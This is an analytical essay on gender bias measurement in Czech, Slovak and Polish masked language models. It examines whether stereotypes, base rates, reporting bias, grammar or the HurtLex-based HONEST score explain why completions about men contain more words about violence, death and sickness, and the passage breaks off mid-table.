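# Violence, death and sickness in language model completions about men, and whether stereotypes explain them

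## What a completion is, and what could make those about men more harmful

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to appear where. When given an unfinished sentence, it adds a word or a passage, which researchers call a completion. Researchers often use completions to look for bias. A researcher writes the start of a sentence about a man, changes only "man" to "woman", and compares the two completions.

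In some of these comparisons, harmful words appear more often in completions about men than in those about women, and many of these words concern violence, death or sickness. Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models*, suggested that the cause is the common association of men with violence, which would make the gap a learned stereotype. That may be right, but at least four other things could produce a similar gap, and they don't apply equally to violence, death and sickness.

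### How a model fills the gap

A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, learns by predicting words hidden in ordinary sentences. To test one, a researcher hides the last word of "My son is a ___." and the model gives a probability to every entry in its fixed vocabulary, using the words on both sides of the gap. A generative model, such as OpenAI's GPT series, works from left to right. Given "My son is a", it gives a probability to every possible next entry, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can always pick the most likely entry or pick partly at random. If it picks partly at random, the same opening can lead to different passages.

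The full stop pushes the masked model towards a single noun that can end the sentence. The generative model can keep writing, so its completion can be violent even when the first word it adds is not, as in "My son is a police officer, and last year a man shot him."

A template is an unfinished sentence with a slot for the subject. The table below shows one template filled with "son" and then "daughter". The probabilities are invented for illustration.

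| Rank | "My son is a ..." | "My daughter is a ..." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | teacher (0.090) | teacher (0.120) |
| 2 | doctor (0.070) | nurse (0.070) |
| 3 | soldier (0.050) | doctor (0.050) |
| 4 | hero (0.040) | singer (0.040) |
| 5 | murderer (0.030) | student (0.029) |
| 6 | student (0.028) | murderer (0.028) |

In this made-up case, "murderer" is almost as likely for the daughter as for the son. A researcher who reads only the five most likely words would still report that one in five completions is harmful for sons and none for daughters. If the researcher read six words, the difference would disappear.

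The score of 0.030 is also not an estimate that three in a hundred sons are murderers. Shwartz and Choi (2020) point out in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that these scores are not real-world frequencies, though researchers often use them as a stand-in for how plausible a statement is.

Chat models are generative models trained further in how to answer people, and that training can hold back unpleasant content about anybody. For this reason, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, expected chatbots to describe social groups at least as positively as people do. A small gap in a chat model could therefore mean that the association is weak, or only that it rarely appears in the model's output.

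### What counts as a stereotype

Nicolas and Caliskan define a stereotype as a characteristic that people associate with a social category, whether they believe it outright or only make the connection automatically. In *Stereotypes and Stereotyping*, Mize and Grigorovicius define it more narrowly, as a widely shared picture of a group that includes some implicit theory of why its members are that way. The narrower definition is more useful here because, under the broad one, almost any difference between a model's completions about men and about women could count as a stereotype, which would leave little to explain.

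The narrower definition also means that somebody has to check whether people hold the belief. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked Americans which of 80 everyday objects they stereotypically connect with men or women. More than half made such a connection for only 13 of the objects. Nobody picked the keyboard, although earlier researchers had treated a link between men and keyboards in image-recognition software as a stereotype. Most readers will recognise the belief that men are violent, but it is much less obvious that people share a belief that men are sick or dead.

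A stereotype can also sit on top of a true difference. In the model that Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, propose, the traits that come to mind for a group are the ones that set it apart, even when they are rare. They measure this with a likelihood ratio,

Pr(trait | group) / Pr(trait | comparison group),

the share of the group with the trait divided by the share of the comparison group with it. Their example is the elderly Floridian. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, but that age group is more common there than in the rest of the United States, so people think of it first and overestimate it.

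Homicide fits this pattern closely. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), in *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*, men make up 90% of the suspects whom police formally deal with for homicide and 81% of the victims. If the world has about as many women as men, the likelihood ratio is about nine for being a suspect and a little over four for being a victim. The global homicide rate that year was 5.8 per 100,000 people, which works out at roughly nine male victims for every 100,000 men. So it is true that men kill, and die by homicide, more often than women. It is false that a typical man does either. (Suspects are not the same as killers, of course, but they are the nearest thing to a worldwide count.)

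Psychologists disagree about how closely everyday stereotypes match such numbers. In a commentary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Bian and Cimpian separate statistical beliefs ("fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus") from generic ones ("mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus"). People accept the generic sentence despite the tiny percentage, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, Bian and Cimpian argue, then accurate guesses about percentages do little to show that stereotypes are accurate. A reply on the same site, *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects in All of Social Psychology*, objects that errors about animals such as mosquitoes and ducks don't directly show what people believe about one another. The objection seems fair, but the distinction is still useful for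 reading templates, because "Men are ___" invites a generic belief, while "The man is ___" could start a news report about one person.

### Violence, death and sickness, and who does what to whom

"Murderer", "dead" and "sick" may all raise a harm score, but they have little else in common. "Murderer" is an accusation, "dead" eventually applies to everyone, and "sick" usually describes a misfortune. Nicolas and Caliskan's taxonomy has separate dimensions for morality, which covers "evil" and "dangerous", and health, which covers having a health problem. It has no separate dimension for death.

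Violent completions also need to be divided by whether the person commits the harm or suffers it. "My son is a murderer" and "A murderer killed my son" are both violent, but only the first presents the son as a violent man. Small changes of wording can swap the roles. Shwartz and Choi tested models with both "The person is ___" and "The person ___". The word "killed" makes the person a victim in the first prompt, but in the second it probably means the person killed somebody. In completions about death and sickness, the person is nearly always the one who suffers. If he causes someone else's death, the completion should be classed as violence.

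A count of violent words doesn't show whether the men in a completion are committing violence, suffering it or policing it. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, distinguish representativeness (how much of what a model associates with a group concerns a given theme) from direction (which end of the theme the group falls on). Completions about men could dwell on violence without casting men as violent, if many of the men in them were victims or police officers. A word count therefore can't establish a stereotype of violent men, which is a claim about direction.

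### Five ways to get the same gap

If the stereotype explanation is right, people believe that men are violent and write accordingly, and the model learns the association from their texts. The gap should then be widest for words such as "murderer" and much narrower for "murdered" or "ill". Stereotypes often exaggerate, so the gap might also be wider than crime figures warrant. That would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's scores are not frequencies and can be compared with crime rates only roughly.

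Real base rates, meaning how often something happens to a group or is done by it, predict a gap between men and women both as victims and as perpetrators, but with exceptions. UNODC's *137 women and girls killed every day* (2025) attributes 60% of the killings of women and girls in 2024 to partners and relatives, against 11% of the killings of men. If the male and female shares of all homicide victims were the same as in 2021, women and girls would be slightly more than half of the people killed by partners or relatives. A model that followed these statistics would therefore produce about as many female victims as male ones, or more, when the sentence is about a killing within the family. The gap also varies by place. The Small Arms Survey (2024), a research organisation, counted more male than female homicide victims in 195 of 222 countries and territories in 2021, and more female victims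 in 13. It also found that women's share of victims tends to be higher where homicide is rare.

The base rate of death over a lifetime is the same for everyone, so men and women can differ only in when and how they die. Whether their base rates of sickness differ depends on the illness. Base rates may explain why "murderer" is more likely after "son" than after "daughter", but murderers are so rare that base rates can't explain why the word would rank near the top of either list.

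Selective writing probably puts it there. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In roughly a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears about 2.8 million times, "breathed" about 725,000 times and "hugged" about 610,000. Writers leave out what readers already know and dwell on what interests them. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) makes the same point about events in general, that people leave common facts unstated and discuss unusual ones at length.

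This selection creates a gap between men and women only if it works differently for the two. News might cover male killers more fully, for instance, or history might record soldiers and rulers, most of them men, along with how they died. Gordon and Van Durme add that reporting bias varies by genre. Shwartz and Choi suggest that training on Wikipedia, with its many entries on dead historical figures, may lead a model to overestimate the likelihood of dying, while training on web pages may lead it to overestimate the likelihood of newsworthy events such as murder and arrest. If this explanation is right and those entries and stories are mostly about men, a model trained on an encyclopedia should mention death more often in completions about men than in those about women, and one trained on news should show the same gap for violence.

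Model size might matter as well. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. They tested the typical colours of objects, though, so their result is weak evidence about reporting bias in who commits murder.

Grammar alone could produce a gap between men and women. In Czech a sick man is *nemocný* and a sick woman is *nemocná*. Dictionaries list the masculine form, so a list of harmful words built from dictionary entries may include *nemocný* and miss *nemocná*. A murderer is *vrah*, but the word for a woman who murders, *vražedkyně*, is longer and rarer, and a model's vocabulary may contain it only in fragments. A masked model with one blank to fill could not then produce it, because it can offer only words that are single vocabulary entries. Czech also uses masculine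 forms for people of unknown sex, so a report of an unsolved killing will use *vrah* even if the killer was a woman. Martinková and colleagues raise the related possibility that sentences about a "person" follow the masculine default. If grammar is the cause, the gap should appear in all three kinds of harm, and English, which marks gender on few nouns and no adjectives, should show little of it.

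The last factor is the scoring method. The Slavic study used the HONEST score, the share of a model's most likely completions that appear in HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words. Other researchers use a toxicity classifier, a program that rates how rude, hateful or threatening a text is. In both methods, people decide in advance what counts as harmful, and they may not distinguish killers from victims or an illness from an insult. The cut-off in the invented example above is also part of the scoring method.

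| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stereotype | Men commit violence in completions more than they suffer it; people hold the same belief when asked | An equal gap for "murdered", "dead" or "sick", with no belief to match |
| Real base rates | Men lead as killers and as victims, but not as victims of partners and relatives; sickness varies by illness | The same gap whatever the crime, country or illness |
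| Selective writing | The gap follows the training text: death from encyclopedias, violence from news | No change when the training text changes |
| Grammar | A gap in languages that mark gender, little in English; "person" behaves like "man" | The same gap in English |
| Scoring method | The gap shrinks, vanishes or reverses under another list, cut-off or classifier | The gap survives several methods and a human reading |

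Several of these explanations can hold at once. One example is the completion *vrah* ("murderer") after "my son". Most murder suspects are men, newspapers write about murder far out of proportion to its frequency, the noun is masculine, and a list of hurtful words may well include it. Czech speakers could also think of men as violent.

Selective writing and stereotypes are especially hard to separate. *Gender stereotypes* (2018), a review by the psychologist Naomi Ellemers, reports that stereotypes affect what people notice and remember about others, and links them to how people communicate about men and women. Mize and Grigorovicius list media representations among the sources of stereotypes, so stereotypes and writing can influence each other. An editor who finds a violent man unremarkable and a violent woman astonishing might even give the woman more space, and the stereotype would then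 narrow the gap between men and women in the text. Tracing a model's completions back to the news therefore doesn't rule out stereotypes, since they may have shaped the news.

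## Czech, Slovak and Polish models: where the stereotype explanation was proposed

The idea that a stereotype explains harmful completions about men comes from a short conference paper on three fairly small models. Martinková and colleagues examined whether models for Czech, Slovak and Polish complete sentences differently depending on the gender of the person in them. Most earlier research had used English or a few other widely spoken languages, and they doubted that results from languages without grammatical gender would carry over. They reported more hurtful completions about men, which they called perhaps surprising, and attributed the difference to words about violence, death and sickness.

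The difference appears in two of the three models. The evidence for its cause is much thinner than the evidence that it exists.

### The templates and the models

The test used 923 templates. Other researchers had written 750 of them for Danish, Swedish and Norwegian models. The team translated these with Google Translate, and a native speaker checked the results. The team wrote the other 173 to target common gender stereotypes in Czech, Slovak and Polish. Of these 173, 85 concern personal attributes ("The woman is very ___"), 35 concern work ("The manager takes care of ___"), 31 concern perceived roles ("It is important for people to be ___") and 22 concern preferences ("Non-binary people do not like ___").

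The hand-written templates have four kinds of subject: male, female, neutral (such as "person" or "children") and non-binary. For the translated templates, the team reports scores only for men and women.

The team began with five masked language models, two of which were multilingual. m-BERT was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-R on web pages in 100. For the Slovak version of "The woman is a ___", m-BERT's top three completions were the fragments "dr", "sv" and "sp". XLM-R's were two punctuation marks and the word "woman". The team concluded that neither model suited the task, so it measured hurtful completions only in the single-language models.

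m-BERT probably offers these fragments so often because a masked model can fill the blank with only one vocabulary entry, and many Slovak words need more than one. In *SlovakBERT*, Pikuliak, Grivalský and colleagues (2021) found that an average Slovak word takes 1.93 entries in m-BERT, 1.63 in XLM-R and 1.43 in SlovakBERT, the model they had built for Slovak alone. SlovakBERT has the same limit to a lesser degree, so it may still be unable to produce long feminine nouns for criminals.

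That left SlovakBERT, Czert for Czech and PolBERT for Polish. All three have between 110 and 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards.

### The scores for men and women

For each template, the team took a model's k most likely completions, with k set to 5, 10 and 20. They calculated the HONEST score, which is the share of these completions that appear in HurtLex.

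| Model | Templates | k = 5, men / women | k = 10, men / women | k = 20, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlovakBERT | Hand-written | 0.044 / 0.041 | 0.067 / 0.035 | 0.070 / 0.031 |
| SlovakBERT | Translated | 0.106 / 0.085 | 0.101 / 0.073 | 0.101 / 0.073 |
| Czert | Hand-written | 0.045 / 0.026 | 0.055 / 0.028 | 0.051 / 0.023 |
| Czert | Translated | 0.121 / 0.115 | 0.132 / 0.107 | 0.118 / 0.093 |
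| PolBERT | Hand-written | 0.019 / 0.052 | 0.038 / 0.046 | 0.042 / 0.046 |
| PolBERT | Translated | 0.100 / 0.113 | 0.096 / 0.105 | 0.102 / 0.103 |

On the hand-written templates at k = 20, SlovakBERT produced 7 words from the list of hurtful words out of every 100 for sentences about men, compared with about 3 for sentences about women. The rate was more than twice as high for men, but most of the words about men were not on the list.

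In every column, SlovakBERT and Czert score higher for men and PolBERT scores higher for women, although PolBERT's gap on the translated templates at k = 20 is only 0.001. The columns are not independent, because the 20 most likely completions include the 10 most likely, which include the top 5.

This overlap makes it possible to work out where in the ranking the hurtful words are. If H(k) is the score at a given k, the share of hurtful words among completions 6 to 10 is 2 × H(10) − H(5), and the share among completions 11 to 20 is 2 × H(20) − H(10). For the hand-written templates, the formulas give these numbers of hurtful words per 100 completions:

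| Model | Ranks 1–5, men / women | Ranks 6–10, men / women | Ranks 11–20, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlovakBERT | 4.4 / 4.1 | 9.0 / 2.9 | 7.3 / 2.7 |
| Czert | 4.5 / 2.6 | 6.5 / 3.0 | 4.7 / 1.8 |
| PolBERT | 1.9 / 5.2 | 5.7 / 4.0 | 4.6 / 4.6 |

Almost all of the Slovak gap comes from words that SlovakBERT ranked sixth or lower. In Polish, the higher score for women comes entirely from the top five words, and men have more hurtful words in ranks 6 to 10. Only Czert shows a clear gap in the same direction throughout the ranking. If SlovakBERT had strong stereotypes about men, they should affect its first few guesses too. They hardly do on the hand-written templates, though on the translated ones men already have the higher score at k = 5.

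The translated templates produced more hurtful words for both men and women than the hand-written ones. Martinková and colleagues suggest that these hurtful completions concern areas other than the common stereotypes their own templates target. The relative gap between men and women is wider on the hand-written templates, though. At k = 20, SlovakBERT's score for men is 2.3 times its score for women on hand-written templates and 1.4 times on translated ones. For Czert the ratios are 2.2 and 1.3. The measured gap therefore depends a good deal on the choice of templates.

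The team reports no significance test, which would estimate how easily chance could produce gaps of this size. It also doesn't give the number of templates for each gender, so readers can't run a proper test from the published scores. As a rough estimate, if the 173 hand-written templates were split evenly among the four kinds of subject, each kind would have about 43. At k = 5, SlovakBERT would then have produced about 216 words each for men and women, and the difference between its scores would amount to less than one hurtful word. PolBERT's difference would be much larger, at about 11 hurtful words for women and 4 for men.

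Under the same assumption, SlovakBERT produces about 61 hurtful words for men and 27 for women at k = 20, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. But the 61 words are not independent observations, because a model that ranks "sick" highly after one sentence about a man will probably do so after several similar ones. A single word could therefore account for a fair part of the gap.

### The abstract and the results disagree about Polish

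Martinková and colleagues write in their abstract that Czech, Slovak and Polish models all produce more hurtful completions about men than about women. In the introduction they say this only of the Czech and Slovak models, and in the conclusion they state that PolBERT produces more hurtful completions about women, which the scores support.

The mismatch remains in the published version, in the proceedings of *The 9th Workshop on Slavic Natural Language Processing 2023* (2023). The entry for Martinková and colleagues in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of such papers, has the same abstract and shows no correction. Stańczak (2023) reprints the paper with the abstract unchanged in her doctoral thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*. In her own summary of the work, however, she attributes the violence, illness and death to the Czech and Slovak models, whereas the abstract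 also includes the Polish models.

Neither a general stereotype nor grammar obviously explains why the Polish results differ from the Czech and Slovak ones. The belief that men are violent is hardly unique to Czechs and Slovaks, and Polish marks gender on nouns and adjectives much as Czech and Slovak do. Either explanation needs some further difference between the models, their training texts or the word lists.

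### How much supports the stereotype explanation

Martinková and colleagues offer the link between men and violence in one sentence, as a hypothesis. For support they point to a table of example completions. The only male and female pair in Czech is this one:

- **"My daughter is a ___":** teacher, actress, grandmother, mother, singer.
- **"My son is a ___":** hero, police officer, gay, murderer, sick.

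"Murderer" fits the hypothesis well because it describes the son as the one who commits violence, and no comparable word appears for the daughter. A police officer may also use force, but his job is to stop crime, and "hero" is praise. "Sick" is unrelated to violence. "Gay" belongs to none of the three themes, although a list of hurtful words may well include it because people use it as an insult.

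The examples contain no completion about a man's death. The word "death" does appear in a Slovak example about non-binary people. The model completed "Non-binary persons deserve ___" with punishment, jail, criticism, death and a cure, while its completions for "People deserve ___" included life, respect and protection. "Death" here expresses hostility towards a group, so it should not be counted with completions that report that somebody has died, and it is not evidence about men.

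The Polish examples show the opposite pattern to the Czech ones. For "They changed the girl into a ___", PolBERT's first completion was "whore", followed by woman, star, princess and man. When "girl" was replaced with "boy", the completions were hero, doctor, star, police officer and soldier, none of which refers to crime.

These are a few sentences from a set of 923, and the team presumably chose them because they were striking. The team doesn't report how many hurtful completions concerned violence, death or sickness, or how often the man was the perpetrator or the victim. They linked the completions to these three themes by reading through the output. Their reading may be accurate, but without counts, readers can't tell whether violence accounts for most of the gap or a small part of it.

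Another problem is that the scoring doesn't account for the sentence around the word. Suppose, to invent an example, that a model completes "Men do not like ___" with "violence". If "violence" is on the list, the completion raises the score for men, even though the sentence describes them as peaceful. In another invented example, "The manager takes care of ___" could end with "the sick", which makes the manager kind. The hand-written set has 22 templates about preferences and 35 about work, so such cases could be common enough to matter. Sorting the completions by theme would not catch them either, so somebody would have to read whole sentences and record who does what.

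The stereotype hypothesis has one good example for violence. It has one example for sickness, but no stated reason why a belief that men are violent would produce it. For death, it has neither an example nor a reason. The team made its templates public, so another researcher could rerun the models and do the missing counts without much trouble.

### Neutral and non-binary subjects

The scores for neutral subjects offer a partial check on whether grammar explains the gap. The Czech word for "person" in the templates, *člověk*, is masculine, so an adjective takes the same form after "Ten člověk je" ("The person is") as after "Ten muž je" ("The man is"). If masculine word forms caused the gap, neutral subjects should score about as high as men.

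| Model, hand-written templates, k = 20 | Men | Neutral | Women | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlovakBERT | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Czert | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| PolBERT | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.018 |

In Czech, Czert's neutral score is about half its score for men and close to its score for women, so something about the word "man" or "son" besides its grammatical gender seems to matter. This is some evidence for the stereotype explanation, or at least for an explanation that depends on what the words mean. The Slovak result is less clear, because SlovakBERT's neutral score lies between its scores for men and women. The comparison is also imperfect in both languages. The neutral templates include subjects such as "children", which is not masculine in Czech, and the team doesn't report how many templates used each word.

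Non-binary subjects received the lowest scores from SlovakBERT and PolBERT. Martinková and colleagues take this to mean that the word "person" influences the models more than "non-binary" does. If so, non-binary subjects should score about the same as neutral ones, but in both models they score far lower. One possible reason is that the Czech and Slovak examples use a different noun for a non-binary person, the feminine *osoba*. SlovakBERT's score for non-binary subjects is almost the same as its score for women, which would fit a grammatical effect in Slovak, though nobody has isolated it.

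Czert doesn't follow this pattern. At k = 5 its score for non-binary subjects was 0.053, higher than for men (0.045), women (0.026) or neutral subjects (0.030). That score fell to 0.032 at k = 20. Some of this may be noise, because the phrase is unfamiliar and the number of templates is unknown.

The hostile Slovak completions about what non-binary people "deserve" are also hard to reconcile with SlovakBERT's low average. A model can have a low HONEST score for a group and still produce vicious completions for particular sentences, because the score is an average. The same could be true of men or women.

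### Valence, arousal and dominance

The team also scored the completions with a second word list, which rates words for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how much excitement or activity it suggests) and dominance (how much power or control it suggests). They measured the share of completions rated above 0.7 on each scale. Since people in the region stereotypically see men as powerful, competent and active, the team expected a biased model to score higher for men on all three.

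They found no substantial gender difference, with the largest gaps around 0.01, and concluded that the models showed no bias on these scales. On the hand-written templates, for example, SlovakBERT's dominance score was 0.030 for men and 0.022 for women, Czert's was 0.028 and 0.022, and PolBERT's was 0.014 and 0.009.

The differences are small, but the dominance score is higher for men in all six comparisons (three models, each with two sets of templates). Some of the gaps are as large, in relative terms, as those in the HONEST scores. On the translated templates, SlovakBERT's dominance score is 57% higher for men (0.033 against 0.021), while its HONEST score at k = 20 is 38% higher. The dominance gaps involve fewer words, which is a fair reason for caution, but it seems inconsistent to treat the HONEST gap as a finding and dismiss the dominance gap.

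On the translated templates, PolBERT's dominance score is 0.030 for men and 0.019 for women, so it connects men more strongly with powerful words, but it does not produce more hurtful words about them. If the dominance scores reflect a stereotype, it is that men are powerful, which need not include violence. The Polish completions for the boy, which include "hero", "police officer" and "soldier", fit that reading.

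The valence results are little evidence either way about violence, death or sickness, because the test counted only words at the high end of the scale. "Murderer" and "dead" are unpleasant words and should be at the low end. Men scored slightly higher than women in five of the six comparisons, but a model could easily produce both more very pleasant words about men ("hero") and more very unpleasant ones ("murderer"). To test for the second, the team would have needed to count low-valence words too.

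### Training texts as a reason for the Polish exception

The three models were trained on quite different kinds of writing. If selective writing causes the gap, the difference in training text could explain why Polish differs, but Martinková and colleagues did not test this.

According to their list, Czert was trained on 28.2 GB of text from the Czech National Corpus, 7.8 GB of news and 0.9 GB of Wikipedia, so at least a fifth of its text was news. SlovakBERT was trained mostly on text from the web. Pikuliak and colleagues collected 17.4 GB from pages with Slovakia's .sk address and added 4.6 GB from an existing web collection, about 0.4 GB of film and television subtitles and 0.3 GB of Wikipedia. Removing duplicate sentences left 19.35 GB.

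PolBERT's texts were subtitles, web pages, parliamentary records and Wikipedia. In its original version, subtitles made up about three quarters of the words. In a later version, from which its developer had removed many duplicates, they made up about a third. (There is some doubt about which model the team tested. Their reference for PolBERT leads to a paper about different Polish models, but the training texts they list are PolBERT's.)

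These differences fit part of the selective-writing explanation. Czert was trained on a large collection of news, a genre that dwells on crime, and showed a gap towards men, while PolBERT had no separate news collection and showed no gap. If characters in subtitles insult women with sexual words more often than they do men, that might help to produce completions such as "whore". But films and television series also contain many murderers, most of whom may be men, so it isn't obvious that a model trained on subtitles should connect men with violence less than a model trained on news.

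The Wikipedia figures are evidence against another part of the explanation. If encyclopedia entries about dead men caused the gap, it should be clearest in PolBERT, which had the largest share of Wikipedia text in its training data. Wikipedia supplied about 7% to 20% of the words for PolBERT, depending on the version, but only 1% or 2% for Czert and SlovakBERT. Words about death might still follow the predicted pattern and be cancelled out by other hurtful words, but this can't be determined from a single combined score.

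Three models are too few to settle any of this. They also differ in language, vocabulary and the version of HurtLex used to score them, and the Slovak and Polish versions contain many entries that are not found in a standard dictionary database. A better test would keep the language and the word list the same and train one model on news and another on subtitles.

### Later work on the three languages

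No published study seems to have repeated the test in Czech, Slovak or Polish. The University of Copenhagen's research database lists only six citations of Martinková and colleagues in Scopus, a large index of academic papers. Later work on these languages has mostly measured other things, though some of it is relevant to interpreting the result.

In *How Gender Interacts with Political Values*, Al Ali and Libovický (2024) studied Czech models of about the same size, including Czert. They tested whether the probabilities the models gave to value judgments matched the political values of real people. They concluded that the models had no systematic values and that the observed biases came from superficial imitation of patterns in the training data. In Czech, this is the closest finding to a direct challenge to the stereotype explanation. If the same is true of hurtful completions, "murderer"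 may follow "my son is a" because similar phrases appeared in the training data, without any general picture of men as violent. But the study examined political values rather than hurtful words, so it only suggests this, and imitated text can itself carry stereotypes.

Fill-in-the-blank tests in general may also be unreliable. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, examined two popular ones, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found that both gave illogical results when suitable control groups were added. They recommended that researchers reconsider using these measures, and published a new Slovak dataset for gender bias. Neither test uses the HONEST score, so these findings don't refute the Slavic study, but they do show why controls matter. The nearest thing to a control in the Slavic study is its set of neutral subjects, and the results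 for those were different in each language.

Newer models write whole stories, which would let a reader see who commits the violence. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, had several large language models write stories in Czech and Slovenian and counted the male and female people in them. Some models mentioned men and women about equally often, while others mentioned far more men. They did not measure harm. A future study that does would need to report it per character, because if most characters are men, most murderers and victims will be men too, even if the model treats male and female characters alike. Templates avoid this problem by fixing the subject in advance.

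*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) uses a test built around 16 named gender stereotypes in English and nine Slavic languages, so stereotypes don't have to be inferred from a list of hurtful words.

Stańczak summarises a study in which she and her colleagues had six multilingual models produce words to go with the names of about 250,000 politicians, in seven other languages. The models connected "dead" with both male and female politicians, but "beautiful" and "divorced" mainly with women. Many of the politicians are presumably dead, and people write about their deaths, which would explain the word without any belief about men. Politicians are an unusual group, and a sentence about a named politician is not much like "My son is a ___". Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a model which connects men with murder must also connect them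 with death.

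## The word list that decides what counts as hurtful, and its results in other languages

The higher scores for men in the Czech and Slovak models are counts of words in HurtLex, a list that began as a collection of Italian insults. It has a category for crime but none for death or illness. Other researchers have used it on models for nine more languages, and the scores were higher for women more often than not.

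### From Italian insults to a multilingual list

The linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled *Le parole per ferire* ("words to hurt") for a committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies on intolerance, xenophobia and racism. Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018), in *Hurtlex*, turned it into a file that a program can search. They started with 1,138 items. After they removed duplicates and ten words that belong only to idioms (such as "crocodile", from "crocodile tears"), 1,072 words were left. De Mauro had sorted the words into 17 categories, which fall into three groups:

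| Group | Categories, with their share of the Italian list |
|---|---|
| Negative stereotypes | Ethnic slurs (3.9%), places and their inhabitants (0.8%), professions (7.5%), physical disabilities (2.1%), cognitive disabilities (6.0%), moral and behavioural defects (7.0%), social and economic disadvantage (1.5%) |
| Slurs beyond stereotypes | Plants (1.5%), animals (9.9%), male genitals (7.1%), female genitals (2.8%), prostitution (5.0%), homosexuality (2.8%) |
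| Other insults | Derogatory words (26.7%), words with potentially negative connotations (7.3%), crime and immoral behaviour (3.3%), the seven deadly sins (4.8%) |

"Murderer" would fit under crime and immoral behaviour. "Sick" could be included under the disability categories or the category for words with potentially negative connotations. "Dead" has no obvious category, though a word for it might still be listed as the translation of an Italian insult.

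To translate the list, the team used BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that links words by meaning. An Italian word can have several meanings, most of them harmless. *Finocchio*, for example, is a station on the Rome metro, a vegetable (fennel) and an offensive word for a gay man. The team therefore labelled each meaning by hand before translating it. Two experts agreed on 87.6% of 200 meanings when they had three labels to choose from. When the team split the middle label in two, two other experts agreed on only 61%.

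The result was two versions of the list in 53 languages. The conservative version translates only the offensive meanings. The inclusive version adds harmless words that people use as insults and words that are negative without being insults. Bassignana and colleagues give "criminal", in its main senses, as an example of a negative word that isn't necessarily an insult. "Murderer" might well belong in the same group, and would then count as hurtful only under the inclusive version. Martinková and colleagues don't report which version they used.

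They also don't report which of their example completions, such as *vrah* ("murderer") and *nemocný* ("sick"), were on the list. The best indirect evidence comes from the Greek version, which Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022) checked in *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words*, keeping "murder" and "murderer" as offensive words about crime. Since every version translates the same Italian meanings, the Czech, Slovak and English lists probably contain "murderer" too, at least in their inclusive form.

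The published examples from the Greek work include "blind", "lame" and "crazy", but not "dead" or "sick", so it remains unclear how completions about death and sickness raised the Czech and Slovak scores. Some of the words that Martinková and colleagues grouped under death may have referred to killing, which would belong with violence.

Crime words are also used differently from insults in ordinary writing. Bassignana and colleagues looked for words on the list in about 6,000 Italian tweets, which were chosen using keywords about immigration and ethnic minorities. Crime was the most common category, at 45%. But "terrorism", "thief" and "stealing" were rarer in more hateful, aggressive or offensive tweets, while "bastard" was more common. The team suggested that crime words are negative without being swear words. If so, a crime word in a completion may show only that the sentence is about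 crime.

### The HONEST score, worked by hand

Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, built the score that the Slavic study later borrowed. For a set of templates T and the K most likely completions of each,

HONEST = Σₜ Σ꜀ 1(c is in HurtLex) / (|T| × K),

where the first sum runs over the templates t and the second over the completions c of each one. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if it isn't, and |T| is the number of templates.

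Take two templates and K = 3, and suppose the list contains "thief" and "pig". These completions are invented:

| Template | Uncle | Aunt |
|---|---|---|
| "The ... is a ___" | teacher, thief, pig | teacher, nurse, pig |
| "The ... dreams of being a ___" | pilot, doctor, star | star, mother, pilot |
| Listed words | 2 | 1 |
| HONEST score | 2 / (2 × 3) = 0.33 | 1 / (2 × 3) = 0.17 |

The uncle's score is twice the aunt's because of a single word. Replacing "thief" with "murderer", if the list contained it, would leave his score at 0.33, because every listed word counts the same. A graded version would be possible, at least in Italian, because Tontodimamma, Fontanella and colleagues (2022), in *An Italian lexical resource for incivility detection in online discourses*, gave each Italian entry a score for how offensive it is.

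### Six languages, and only one in which men scored higher

Nozza and colleagues tested BERT-type and GPT-2 models for English, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Romanian. They combined 15 templates with 14 terms for men and 14 for women, for a total of 420 sentences per language. They report that the models completed a sentence with a hurtful word 4.3% of the time. The models completed 9% of the sentences about women with words about sexual promiscuity, and 4% of those about men with words about homosexuality. These models are long out of date, so the figures are now of historical interest.

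The 4.3% matches the average of the rates for nine HurtLex categories across all the languages and both kinds of model, which is different from the share of completions that are hurtful. In Romanian, the nine rates add up to about 50% for men and 25% for women, yet the only Romanian model had an HONEST score of 4.6%, so the category rates must be percentages of something other than all completions. They are useful for comparing men with women in the same language, but they are a poor guide to how common hurtful completions were.

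The results for homosexuality also differ widely between languages. Italian and French models account for about nine tenths of the average. In English, both BERT-type models and GPT-2 produced slightly more words in this category about women.

Nozza and colleagues don't give a total for each gender, but adding up their nine categories for the BERT-type models gives a rough one:

| Language | Nine categories together, men / women | Derogatory words, men / women | Crime, men / women |
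|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 26.1 / 32.4 | 11.3 / 7.9 | 1.17 / 0.00 |
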